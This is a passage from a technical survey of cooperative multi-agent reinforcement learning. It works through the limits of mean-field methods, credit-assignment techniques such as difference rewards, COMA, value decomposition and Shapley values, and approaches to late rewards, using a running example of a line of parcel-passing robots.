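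Carmona and Laurière recommend mean-field methods for very large populations of similar agents, such as those in ride-sharing, power grids, robot swarms and epidemics. They recommend keeping track of individual agents when the agents are few, differ from one another, or depend strongly on particular partners.

### The one robot that matters

The parcel line violates these assumptions. If nine of ten robots always pass and one always keeps, the average action is 90% "pass" and the team never earns anything. If all ten instead pass with probability 0.9, the average is still 90% "pass" in expectation, but the team succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A Q-function of the average action can't distinguish the two teams.

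The problem gets worse with more robots. If one robot in a line of $N$ switches from passing to keeping, the distribution of actions moves by $2/N$ and the return drops from 1 to 0. Any bound on the change in return per unit change in the distribution must therefore be at least $N/2$, which is 5 for ten robots and 500 for a thousand. In the two-road problem, one driver switching roads changes the travel time on road A by only $60/N$ minutes. Subsampling the robots also fails because the return can depend on a single robot, and a random sample of three robots out of ten includes the holder only 30% of the time.

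Shrinking the neighbourhood removes both the averaging error and the benefit of averaging. If robot 1 averages over robot 2 alone, the average is robot 2's action, and the method becomes ordinary pairwise learning. Averaging also doesn't help with the sparse reward, because the team still has to deliver a parcel before it has anything to learn from.

### Classes, graphs and weights

The parcel line is an extreme case. More often a population has several kinds of agent, such as cars and buses, and the obvious fix is to keep one average per kind. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for mean-field Q-learning, using a mean action for each type. It tests the method in grid battles between several teams and in a predator-prey game where the agents must first work out the others' types.

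Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the classes cost. Suppose class $m$ has $N_m$ members and there are $N$ agents in all. If agents respond to the overall mix of classes and states, the error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_m \sqrt{N_m}$$

For $K$ equal classes this equals $\sqrt{K/N}$, which is 0.01 for ten thousand identical agents and 0.1 for a hundred classes of a hundred agents. If agents respond to the distribution within each class separately, the error is proportional to $\sum_m 1/\sqrt{N_m}$, so small classes dominate it. With 9,995 cars and 5 ambulances, the factor is about 0.01 when ambulances count only as a tiny part of traffic, and about 0.46 when drivers react to the ambulances as a group. Both results need a condition on discounting like the one in Gu and colleagues.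 On the parcel line every robot would be its own class, so the first formula gives an error factor of 1 for any number of robots.

Anand and colleagues handle types without separate averages by storing each agent's type as a fixed part of its state. This enlarges the state set, and the computation needed for subsampling grows exponentially with the size of that set. Their model also has a global agent, which lets one influential individual keep its own state while the rest of the population is still averaged. The parcel's position in the parcel line does not fit as the global state, because their global state changes only through the global agent's own action, and in the line the holder moves the parcel.

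When agents are alike but connected differently, mean-field methods can use a *graphon*, a function that gives the strength of the link between any two positions in an infinitely large network. Each position then has its own weighted average of the others. Anand and colleagues note that graphon methods assume that the finite networks converge to such a limit as they grow. Dense networks can have informative limits, but in a line of $N$ robots only a fraction $2/N$ of all pairs are linked, so the limit has no links. The exponential decay of influence with distance is a more useful structure in that case.

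One can also weight each neighbour in the average by its causal effect, which is how much the outcome would change if that neighbour alone acted differently. On the parcel line, only the holder's action matters at each step, so the holder would get all the weight and the average would equal its action. The weights would have to change at every step as the parcel moves, and an agent that could compute them would already know how much each neighbour affected the outcome.

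## Dividing a shared reward among the agents

An agent can weight its partners by their effect on the outcome only if it knows those effects. A team reward doesn't show them, because every agent receives the same number whatever it did. Credit assignment across agents tries to recover these effects, but each agent's contribution is hard to distinguish from the others' when contributions add up, and there is usually no reward to divide when the reward requires everyone to act correctly.

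### What a sum hides

Suppose each of $N$ agents picks one of two actions at random. One action adds 1 to the team reward and the other subtracts 1. The team reward then has variance $N$, and each agent accounts for $1/N$ of that variance.

An agent that saw its own contribution would need to try each action once. An agent that sees only the team reward has to compare the average rewards after the two actions. The true difference is 2, but after $m$ rounds, half with each action, variation in the partners' contributions gives the estimated difference a standard error of $2\sqrt{(N-1)/m}$. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs $m = 4(N-1)$ rounds, which is 36 for ten agents and 3,996 for a thousand. The agents can all learn from the same rounds, so the whole team also needs about $4N$ rounds.

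Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no algorithm can avoid most of this cost. Their game has one step and $n$ agents with two actions each, one paying 1 and the other 0, and the learner sees only the average. The proof counts possible outcomes:

1. The average can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different sequences of rewards.
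2. A deterministic learner turns each sequence into one final joint policy, so it has at most $(n+1)^m$ policies to end up with.
3. If coin tosses decide which action is right for each agent, any fixed policy is right for about half the agents. The probability that it is nearly optimal is at most $e^{-0.32n}$.
4. Unless $(n+1)^m$ is large enough to make up for that tiny probability, the learner fails in at least one such game.

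The resulting minimum is

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - 1.39}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials, or about 7 for 100 agents, 46 for 1,000 and 2,800 for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng illustrate the last case with a city's traffic lights and speak of the order of 100,000 days of experience, which leaves out the constant and the logarithm. The bound is still close to what is achievable. A learner can have every agent play its first action, then switch one agent at a time and watch whether the average rises, which takes $n+1$ trials.

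If every agent sees its own reward, the number of trials needed grows only as $\log n$, because each trial gives every agent a sample of its reward that isn't mixed with the others' rewards. A larger team only raises the chance that some agent's samples are unrepresentative. The theorem assumes that each agent directly affects a few known neighbours and that the exploration policy visits every local situation often enough. After estimating a model of the whole network, the learner must still solve it, which can take a lot of computation.

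Bagnell and Ng also trained agents with REINFORCE to reboot failing computers in a ring, where a computer fails more often if its neighbour has failed. With the team reward, the number of samples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of computers. With rewards from the neighbourhood only, it stayed about the same as the ring grew to more than 100 computers, although this version isn't guaranteed to reach the best joint policy.

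### A reward that needs everyone

Lowe and colleagues work through a case in which the shared reward usually stays the same when one agent changes its action, whereas a reward that is a sum over agents would change at least a little. Each of $N$ agents picks action 1 with probability $\theta_i = 0.5$, and the team earns 1 only if every agent picks it. The policy-gradient estimate for agent $i$ from a single round is the reward multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of its action. That derivative is $+2$ for action 1 and $-2$ for the other action.

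The estimate is therefore zero in every round except those in which all agents pick action 1, and then it is positive for every agent. One sample points in the right direction with probability

$$0.5^N,$$

which is 1 in 1,024 for ten agents and about one in a million for twenty. The remaining samples point nowhere. The variance of the estimate actually shrinks as the team grows, but its mean shrinks faster. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is about $0.5^{N/2}$, or 0.03 for ten agents.

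The parcel line has the same odds. Lowe and colleagues use the example to motivate a critic that takes all the agents' actions as input, which removes the uncertainty about what the partners did. But the critic can't learn that the reward exists until the agents first succeed, and until then there is no reward for any method to divide.

### Partners' exploration as gradient noise

Policy-gradient methods feel the first obstacle, the noise of partners, in a form that theory can measure. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient. One uses a critic for the joint action. The other uses a critic for the agent's own action, with the partners averaged out. Both have the same mean, and the extra variance of the first is at most

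$$(N-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage any agent's action can have when its partners' actions are fixed, and $B$ is the largest size of $\nabla \log \pi^i$. The extra variance can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

The bound is exact in the game with contributions of $\pm 1$. With one step and evenly split choices, $\epsilon = 1$ and $B = 2$, so the bound is $4(N-1)$. The joint estimate for an agent has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 6 for ten agents and about 20 for a hundred. The estimate from the agent's own critic is always 2.

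This comparison assumes that both critics are exact. To learn an exact critic for its own action, an agent must average over many rounds of its partners' choices, so part of the noise moves from the policy update into the critic's training.

### Difference rewards

The oldest remedy replaces the team reward with each agent's effect on it. Amato traces these *difference rewards* to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. Each agent $i$ receives

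$$D^i = r(s, a) - r\bigl(s, (a^{-i}, c^i)\bigr),$$

the team reward minus the reward the team would have earned if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c^i$. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change of action that raises $D^i$ raises the team reward by the same amount. In the $\pm 1$ game the partners' contributions cancel, and the agent is back to needing one trial per action.

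The choice of default strongly affects how often the robots receive a useful signal. Suppose ten robots on the parcel line each toss a coin to decide whether to pass or keep, and a simulator reruns the episode once per robot with that robot's choice replaced by the default. If the default is "keep", every robot receives a difference reward of 0 after a failed delivery, because changing one choice to "keep" would not make it succeed. If the default is "pass" and exactly one robot kept the parcel, that robot receives −1 and the others receive 0. This happens in 10 of 1,024 episodes, ten times as often as a delivery. But a designer who knows that "pass" is the right default already knows the solution.

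Difference rewards do not detect when two robots both choose "keep", under either default. They also fail to detect redundant help. Suppose robot 1 must open a gate, after which either robot 2 or robot 3 can push a cart through, and the default is to do nothing. If all three act, robot 1 receives 1 and the other two receive 0, because the team needs only one of them. If robot 2 then stops helping, robot 3's difference reward rises to 1, which corrects the error, but the signal depends on the order in which agents stop helping.

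Computing each difference reward also requires a simulator that can replay the same situation. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that StarCraft, like the real world, doesn't allow this.

### The counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned critic and the default action with the agent's own policy. Their method, COMA, trains one central critic $Q(s, a)$ and gives agent $i$ the advantage

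$$A^i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid h^i)\, Q\bigl(s, (a^{-i}, b)\bigr)$$

where $h^i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions. The sum is a counterfactual baseline. It gives the value the agent would expect if it drew a fresh action from its policy while its partners' actions stayed as they were. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives two motives for it, less variance and better credit, because it subtracts the value that the critic attributes to the other agents.

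COMA's critic takes the partners' actions as input and has one output for each of agent $i$'s own actions, so a single pass through the network provides everything in the formula. A critic with one output per joint action would be far too large.

With an exact critic, the baseline works well on the parcel line. If ten robots choose at random, the first robot's "pass" has a value of 1/512 and "keep" has a value of 0, so the baseline is 1/1,024 and passing has an advantage of 1/1,024. The nine robots without the parcel get an advantage of exactly 0, however the episode ends. In the $\pm 1$ game, the baseline removes all the noise from partners. Kuba and colleagues showed that, in general, COMA's extra variance over an agent's own exact critic is at most $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, with no factor for team size.

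The variance caused by the agent's own exploration remains. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent picks three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values are 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is the policy's average, 11.7, and the gradient estimate has a variance of 1,015. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes this variance, which gives more weight to rare actions. In the example, it is about 43.7 and reduces the variance to 673. With this baseline, the gradient norms of multi-agent PPO varied less on all eight tasks they tested, and both PPO and COMA performed better.

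No baseline changes the average direction of the gradient, which limits what COMA can fix. In the climbing game with random play, agent 1's average advantage is still −2.89 for $a$ and 5.11 for $c$, so the agents drift towards $c$. Each agent gets a precise estimate of its own effect, but that effect is measured with a partner who plays badly.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles where units could not see beyond their firing range. They compared COMA with versions that each lacked one component, running 35 trials per method. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

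| Battle | Scripted rule | Independent critics, better of two | Central critic for the state | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 35 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines a side | 66 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths a side | 70 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots a side | 63 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

Among the learners, COMA won most often in all four battles, but its lead over both central critics is clear only in the battle with five wraiths. In the other three, its confidence interval overlaps at least one central critic's. In the last battle, a scripted rule that moves units into range and concentrates their fire won more often than any learner did on average. Foerster and colleagues tuned their settings only on the five-marine battle. They found that the difficulty of exploring as a team limited scaling more than the size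 of the critic did.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition learns the division of the team's value along with the value itself. In 2017 Sunehag and colleagues introduced value-decomposition networks, or VDN, which write the joint Q-function as a sum of one function per agent:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(h, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q^i(h^i, a^i)$$

Training works as in deep Q-learning, with the team reward in the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{tot}}(h', a')$. No agent has a reward of its own. The error in the sum flows back into every $Q^i$, and over many joint actions only a split that matches the agents' contributions fits. Finding the maximum takes little computation, because each agent can maximise its own term. After training, each agent keeps its $Q^i$ and acts alone.

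In the $\pm 1$ game, VDN's sum of per-agent values is exact. VDN still needs a number of trials roughly proportional to the size of the team, because Bagnell and Ng's lower bound holds for any learner that sees only the team reward. Their global learner used the same kind of decomposition, fitted by least squares.

The climbing game shows what a sum cannot represent. In a sum, switching from $b$ to $a$ must change the value by the same amount whatever the partner plays. In the payoff table, the switch gains 41 if the partner plays $a$ and loses 37 if the partner plays $b$. The sum that best fits all nine cells, weighted equally, is:

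| | Agent 2: $a$ | Agent 2: $b$ | Agent 2: $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: $a$** | −9.2 | −10.6 | 0.8 |
| **Agent 1: $b$** | −8.6 | −9.9 | 1.4 |
| **Agent 1: $c$** | −1.2 | −2.6 | 8.8 |

The fit assigns −9.2 to the best joint action, whose true value is 11, and overrates $(c, c)$, whose true value is 5, so agents that each maximise their own term play $(c, c)$.

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows more than a sum. A mixing network combines the agents' values, and its weights depend on the full state during training but can never be negative, so that

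$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q^i} \ge 0$$

Raising any agent's value can then never lower the team's, and each agent can still maximise its own value separately. The team's value can also represent rewards that require every agent to cooperate. In the game where all agents must pick action 1, for example, $Q_{\text{tot}}$ can stay near 0 until every $Q^i$ is high. This does not help the agents find the reward, though, because every failed joint action still gives the same result.

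Under QMIX, an agent's ranking of its actions still cannot depend on the action its partner chooses at the same time. The climbing game requires that dependence, because $a$ is the best reply to $a$ and $b$ is the best reply to $b$. The best monotone fit to the game's nine payoffs also ranks $(c, c)$ first.

QPLEX (2020) removes this limit. It requires only that the best joint action consist of each agent's individually best action:

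$$Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a) = V_{\text{tot}}(h) + \sum_{i} \lambda^i(h, a)\,\Bigl[Q^i(h^i, a^i) - \max_b Q^i(h^i, b)\Bigr], \qquad \lambda^i > 0$$

Each bracket is zero for an agent's best action and negative otherwise, and the weights $\lambda^i$ may depend on the joint action. For the climbing game, $V_{\text{tot}} = 11$ and both agents' best action is $a$. The weights then scale the penalties to −41 for $(a, b)$ and −4 for $(b, b)$, so the decomposition matches the table exactly.

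A function that can represent the value of $(a, a)$ still needs data in which the agents play it. If both agents normally play $c$ and each explores in 5% of rounds, split evenly between $a$ and $b$, they play $(a, a)$ on average once in 1,600 rounds. QPLEX's extra flexibility also hasn't made it clearly better in practice. In the StarCraft-style battles in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026), QPLEX did about as well as QMIX on most maps, learned more slowly on one and learned nothing on another.

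### Shapley values

Difference rewards gave the robots that could push the cart nothing, because each was replaceable. The *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory avoids this by considering every possible order in which the agents could join the team. Let $v(C)$ be the team's return if only the agents in the set $C$ act and the rest take a default action. Agent $i$'s credit is its average marginal contribution:

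$$\phi^i = \sum_{C \,\subseteq\, \text{team without } i} \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

In the gate example, robot 1 completes the working team whenever at least one pusher has joined before it, which happens in four of the six orders. Robots 2 and 3 each complete it in one order. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to the team's return of 1. Difference rewards don't always add up to the team's return. When all ten robots on the parcel line pass, each robot's difference reward against "keep" is 1, for a total of 10, while each Shapley value is 0.1.

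The formula needs the value of every subset of the team. There are 8 subsets for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Sampling random orders takes less computation, but the estimates are noisy when the reward depends on every agent taking part. In a line of a hundred robots, each order gives all the credit to the last robot to join, so a given robot's sample is 1 in about 1% of orders and 0 in the rest. Estimating its credit to within about 10% takes roughly 9,900 orders, or a million evaluations of $v$, to divide a single reward.

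Most of those evaluations are of teams that never existed, so the *Shapley Q-value* (2020) and similar methods estimate them with learned critics. The estimates therefore depend on the critic being accurate for joint actions it may have seen rarely or never. These methods also need a default action again, since computing $v(C)$ requires an assumption about the absent agents.

### Individual rewards, team spirit and lazy agents

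Designers can often observe each agent's results as well as the team reward. A game engine records which player dealt the damage, and a warehouse records which robot delivered the shelf. Rewarding each agent for its own results removes the noise from its partners' actions, but it also encourages selfishness. Foerster and colleagues note that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to sacrifice for the greater good.

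OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, handled this with a weight that its designers called *team spirit*. Each of the five heroes received

$$\tilde r^i = (1-\tau)\, r^i + \tau\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r^j$$

and the designers raised $\tau$ during training. The five mixed rewards always add up to the same total as the individual ones, so $\tau$ changes only who receives them. If one hero earns 1 and the rest nothing, that hero keeps 1 at $\tau = 0$, 0.6 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.2 at $\tau = 1$.

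The effect on learning is large even with five agents. In the $\pm 1$ game, an agent's own contribution enters its mixed reward with weight $1 - \tau + \tau/5$, and its partners' contributions add noise with a standard deviation of $2\tau/5$. The ratio of weight to noise is 3 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $\tau = 1$. A low $\tau$ lets each agent learn basic skills quickly.

An agent needs a high $\tau$ to give up some of its own reward for the team's benefit. Suppose an action lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the reward of each of its four partners by 1, a net gain of 3 for the team. The agent's mixed reward changes by $-(1-\tau) + 0.6\tau$, which is positive only if $\tau$ exceeds 0.625. The schedule therefore has to start with $\tau$ low enough for the agents to learn, then raise it enough for them to cooperate. Every change in $\tau$ also alters the action values that the critic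 is learning.

A team reward can also produce a *lazy agent*, a term from Sunehag and colleagues' work on VDN for an agent that learns to do little because a partner already earns the reward. The agent may be unable to tell its own effect from its partner's, in which case better credit assignment helps, or its effect may really be negative for now. Suppose a skilled robot delivers a shelf 90% of the time on its own, but only 70% of the time while an unskilled partner blocks the aisle trying to help. The partner's counterfactual credit for helping is then −0.2 relative to staying idle. This credit is correct, but the partner learns from it to stay idle, even though two skilled robots would deliver almost twice as much. Rewarding the partner individually for its own deliveries would keep it practising.

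### Local rewards with dependence graphs

In January 2026 Le and Ta proposed a way to use individual rewards without making the agents selfish. Every agent still maximises the sum of all rewards, but it ignores those it cannot yet have influenced. They define a dependence graph with an edge from agent $j$ to agent $i$ whenever $j$ can affect $i$'s next state. The graph may change from state to state. Let $T_{ji}$ be the number of steps before agent $j$'s influence can first reach agent $i$. Agent $j$'s gradient for its action at time $t$ then counts agent $i$'s rewards only from step $t + T_{ji}$ onwards:

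$$\nabla \log \pi^j(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k \ge t + T_{ji}} \gamma^{k}\, r_k^i$$

The omitted rewards contribute zero on average, so leaving them out reduces noise without adding bias. On the parcel line where only robot $N$ is rewarded, truncated Q-functions left robot 1 with no gradient. Omitting only these rewards still lets robot 1 count robot $N$'s reward, because that reward arrives when robot 1's influence reaches robot $N$.

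According to their theorem, the number of samples needed to reach an approximate stationary point falls by a factor of $N^2/\Gamma$ compared with the ordinary policy gradient, where $\Gamma$ is the sum over all pairs of agents of the largest expected value of $\gamma^{T_{ji}}$. For a hundred agents on a line, each affecting its two neighbours, $\Gamma$ is about 1,720 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the reduction is about sixfold. For a thousand agents it is about fiftyfold. If every agent affects every other within a step, there is almost no reduction.

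The true graph is usually unknown, so Le and Ta learn it. One network predicts agent $j$'s action from $j$'s own state. A second network also sees agent $i$'s state before and after the action. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty about $j$'s action by more than 10%, the method adds an edge between the two agents, because agent $i$'s next state must reflect what $j$ did.

They tested it on level-based foraging, a grid world where agents collect food and several agents must work together to collect a heavy item. Three scenarios used the standard rewards. In the other three, food required at least two agents but only the strongest received a reward, which puts agents that maximize only their own reward at a disadvantage. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the runs.

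| Algorithm | Individual rewards | Team reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

With the standard rewards, agents trained on individual rewards beat those trained on the team reward, but failed to learn in two of three scenarios when only the strongest agent was rewarded. The learned graph did nearly as well as a hand-made one that linked agents within two steps of each other.

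The learned graph brought no overall improvement on SMAClite, an open-source version of the StarCraft battles. Le and Ta name two likely weaknesses. The method assumes that an agent can tell from its own state which other agents affect it, and the learned graph mostly captures the influence of actions, so it can miss how one agent's position affects another.

### Hypergraph credit

*HySTAR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides the team's advantage among the agents by learned weights, without access to individual rewards. When a critic regroups agents during an episode, for example because one dies, the meaning of each part of its value estimate also changes. *HySTAR* therefore fixes the groups before training. It arranges the agents in a ring by index and groups each agent with the next $k$. These groups form a *hypergraph*, a structure whose links can join more than two members.

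The method then works in four steps:

1. An attention network turns all the agents' recent observations into one set of features per agent.
2. A critic scores each agent together with each other member of its group, given both their actions. An agent's value is the sum of its scores, and the team's value is half the sum over all agents.
3. The agents' values, together with a second learned score, pass through a softmax to give weights $w^i$ that add up to 1.
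4. Each agent's policy update uses the advantage $A^i = N w^i A$, where $A$ is the advantage of the whole team.

With four agents, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a team advantage of 1, the agents receive 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the team advantage is −1, these values become negative, so the agent with the highest weight gets the most blame. Because all agents always receive the same sign, HySTAR can vary how much each agent learns from an outcome but, unlike COMA, cannot credit one agent for playing well in a round that went badly.

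Luo and colleagues report that HySTAR had the best median win rate, sometimes tied, on 11 of 12 StarCraft maps, and the highest success rate in all six football scenarios. On a map with 6 units against 8, HySTAR won 98.3% of battles and MAPPO 88.3%. In football corner kicks, their success rates were 74.9% and 65.5%. But MAT, a transformer that chooses the agents' actions in sequence, matched HySTAR's median on eight of the 12 maps and beat it on the map with 6 units against 8.

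The comparison with MAPPO also mixes two changes. HySTAR's agents pool their observations during play, whereas each MAPPO agent acts only on its own. Pooled observations would help in battles with a limited field of view even if every agent had the same advantage. In an ablation on one hard map, Luo and colleagues kept the features the same and varied the groups, and the fixed ring beat groups that changed during play. This result supports using stable groups but doesn't isolate the effect of the credit weights.

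### Explicit credit against a well-tuned shared reward

MAPPO is the natural baseline for all these methods because it gives every agent the same team advantage instead of dividing it. In results collected by Luo and colleagues, MAPPO had a higher median win rate than QMIX on all 12 StarCraft maps, including 88% to 9% with 6 units against 8 and 94% to 39% with 27 against 30. In Le and Ta's SMAClite battles, QMIX was consistently strong and MAPPO was unstable. Le and Ta used tuned settings for QMIX but took MAPPO's from an existing library, and they blame those settings for the instability. The difference between the two comparisons seems to come more from tuning than from how each method assigns credit.

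COMA's lead over a shared advantage in 2017 came from lightly tuned baselines, and Kuba and colleagues note that COMA still has high variance. The evidence for their own lower-variance baseline is clearer because they added it to an existing PPO implementation. It improved training by reducing noise without changing the average gradient.

So there is little evidence that dividing a team reward reliably beats a plain shared one when both are well tuned. The signal-to-noise ratio may explain why. With 27 agents, noise from partners means each agent needs about a hundred rounds to compare two actions, and a simulator supplies millions. The noise would matter far more with a thousand agents, or when each episode is expensive. The largest clean gain here, from 0.68 to 0.89 for IPPO in foraging, came from using individual rewards that the team reward had discarded.

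## Spreading a late reward over the steps that earned it

Dividing a reward among agents at one step assumes that the step has a reward. In a long task with a single reward at the end, the team first has to reach it, then work out which of its many earlier steps led to it.

### Finding the reward at all

If $N$ robots choose at random, they deliver the parcel with probability $2^{-N}$. A fast simulator can partly make up for this low probability. At 100,000 steps per second, twenty robots take about three and a half minutes on average to make their first delivery, but forty robots would take about 14 years.

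Until the first delivery, every return is 0, so the updates carry no information about which choices are good. The policies may still drift. If each of ten robots drifts to passing only 40% of the time, the team delivers about once in 9,500 episodes.

Having each robot explore more on its own doesn't solve this. If the robots normally keep the parcel and each tries "pass" 5% of the time, all ten pass in the same episode about once in $10^{13}$ episodes. Raising the rate to 50% restores the odds of 1 in 1,024, and independent random choices can't do better unless the robots already favour the right action. Robot 10 also gets hardly any practice, because when the robots act at random, the parcel reaches it in time in only one episode in 512.

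*Coordinated exploration* links the agents' random choices. If one coin toss per episode decides whether all ten robots pass or all ten keep, the team delivers in half of the episodes on average. This works because one of the two possible outcomes is the right joint plan. If the task required some robots to pass and others to hold still, the team would never deliver this way.

*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) introduces AREL, which spreads a late reward over earlier steps, and compares it with MAVEN. MAVEN, a method from 2019, gives all agents a shared random variable at the start of an episode and has them stick to the matching behaviour until the end. The test was a StarCraft battle of three units against five, with the whole reward withheld until the end. Over five runs, AREL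 earned more reward and won more often. However, that reward measured performance on a continuous scale, so even lost battles gave the agents something to learn from. In the parcel line, the reward for every failure is exactly 0, so spreading it over ten steps gives the agents nothing to learn from.

Another option is a bonus for reaching new states. If the team earns a small bonus whenever the parcel gets further than before, robot 1 discovers its pass after two tries on average, then robot 2 does, and so on. Ten robots need about 20 episodes if each keeps passing after earning its bonus. The bonus has to fade as the states become familiar, so the reward changes during training.

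A *curriculum* begins with easier versions of the task. The parcel can start at robot 10, where one correct choice is enough, then at robot 9 once robot 10 has learned, and so on back to robot 1. Each stage adds one new choice, so its first reward comes after about two episodes. VACL, a 2021 method, generates such a sequence automatically and also increases the number of agents. It reached 98% coverage with 100 agents in a game where they must spread out over landmarks. The method needs a simulator that can start an episode anywhere, which isn't possible in a real warehouse.

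### Decisions that last longer

*Hierarchical methods* make some decisions last for many steps, often by having a manager set goals for the other agents. A lone walker that must take ten steps in one particular direction succeeds once in 1,024 attempts if it chooses at random at every step, and half the time if one random choice covers all ten steps. Longer actions don't help on the parcel line, since each robot makes only one choice that matters, but a manager whose orders cover several robots does. With one random order for robots 1 to 5 and another for robots 6 to 10, the team delivers in one episode out of four.

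A manager also shortens the delay. In a 1,000-step task with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.00004 at the start. A manager that decides every 20 steps makes only 50 decisions, and if it discounts once per decision, the same reward is discounted to about 0.6. However, the manager's own learning problem is non-stationary, because the same order produces different behaviour as the workers learn.

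RODE, a 2020 method in which a selector assigns each agent a role for several steps at a time, beat earlier algorithms on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps. Those maps normally give rewards for damage throughout the battle, so this is weak evidence that RODE works when rewards are rare. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam et al., 2026) applied longer-lasting decisions to communication. It sorts the agents into soft groups, keeps the groups for $K$ steps, and makes messages within a group more likely. Choosing who talks to whom afresh at every step would mean choosing among $2^{N(N-1)}$ patterns of links for $N$ agents. SCoUT trained teams of hundreds of agents, and in a pursuit game it used about 12 times as many as earlier work.

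### Paying for progress

Designers can also add a reward for getting closer to the goal. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained three agents with QMIX on a foraging grid where food gives a reward only if enough agents lift it together. With that reward alone, the agents succeeded in 0.1% of test episodes after 100,000 training episodes. Extra rewards, based on features such as nearness to food and readiness to lift jointly, raised this to between 94% and 96%.

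Extra rewards can also teach the wrong thing, such as hovering near food without lifting it. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, guards against this. A potential $\Phi(s)$ scores how promising each state is, and every step pays the change in the score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When an agent sums its discounted shaping rewards over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term doesn't depend on what the agents do, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, a final potential of 0 is the only condition on $\Phi$. In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to games, showing that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria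 unchanged.

On the parcel line, let $\Phi$ be 0.1 times the number of passes so far, with $\gamma = 1$. Each of the first nine passes earns 0.1 immediately. The tenth ends the episode and earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. If the parcel gets stuck after four passes, the last step deducts 0.4 and the total is 0, as it was without shaping. Mutual "keep" therefore remains a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that switches to passing gains 0.1 and loses it at the end.

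The shaping rewards still help, because a learner sees the gain for passing right away and learns about the deduction more slowly. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that such shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with suitable initial values, so a good potential guides early exploration without changing which policy is best.

### What each step should earn

Even after a team has found a reward, the delay makes it hard to credit the choices that earned it. In a ten-step episode, ten robots make 100 choices, but only the ten made by holders matter. A policy-gradient method that credits the full return to every choice reinforces all 100 after a delivery, and the effect on the irrelevant ones averages out only over many deliveries. A critic that updates each step's value from the next step's has less noise but passes value back only one step per update, so a reward at the end of a 1,000-step task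 takes about 1,000 updates to affect the value of the first step.

*Reward redistribution* replaces the late reward with payments along the way, which a learned model computes. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019 for single agents, trains a network to predict the return from the episode so far and pays each step the change in the prediction. *RREDCoT* (2026), which applies the idea to the reasoning steps of language models, gives the condition for an optimal redistribution:

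$$\bar r_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the expected redistributed reward for step $t$, and $Q$ is the Q-function of the original task with its late reward, so each step receives the amount by which it changed the team's expected return. The expected sum of later redistributed rewards is then zero, so an agent only has to consider the immediate reward.

The right reward for each step depends on how good the team is. The table gives these rewards for ten robots on the parcel line, all with the same probability of passing.

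| Event | Robots pass 50% of the time | Robots pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 passes | +0.001 | +0.039 |
| Robot 1 keeps | −0.001 | −0.349 |
| Robot 10 passes | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Robot 10 keeps | −0.5 | −0.9 |

In an untrained team, robot 10's pass should get half the reward because the unlikely part, nine passes in a row, has already happened. In a skilled team, the credit for passing is small and varies far less from robot to robot, while the penalties for keeping are large. A model that learned the untrained team's values early in training would be wrong later, so it must keep learning while the agents do.

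### AREL

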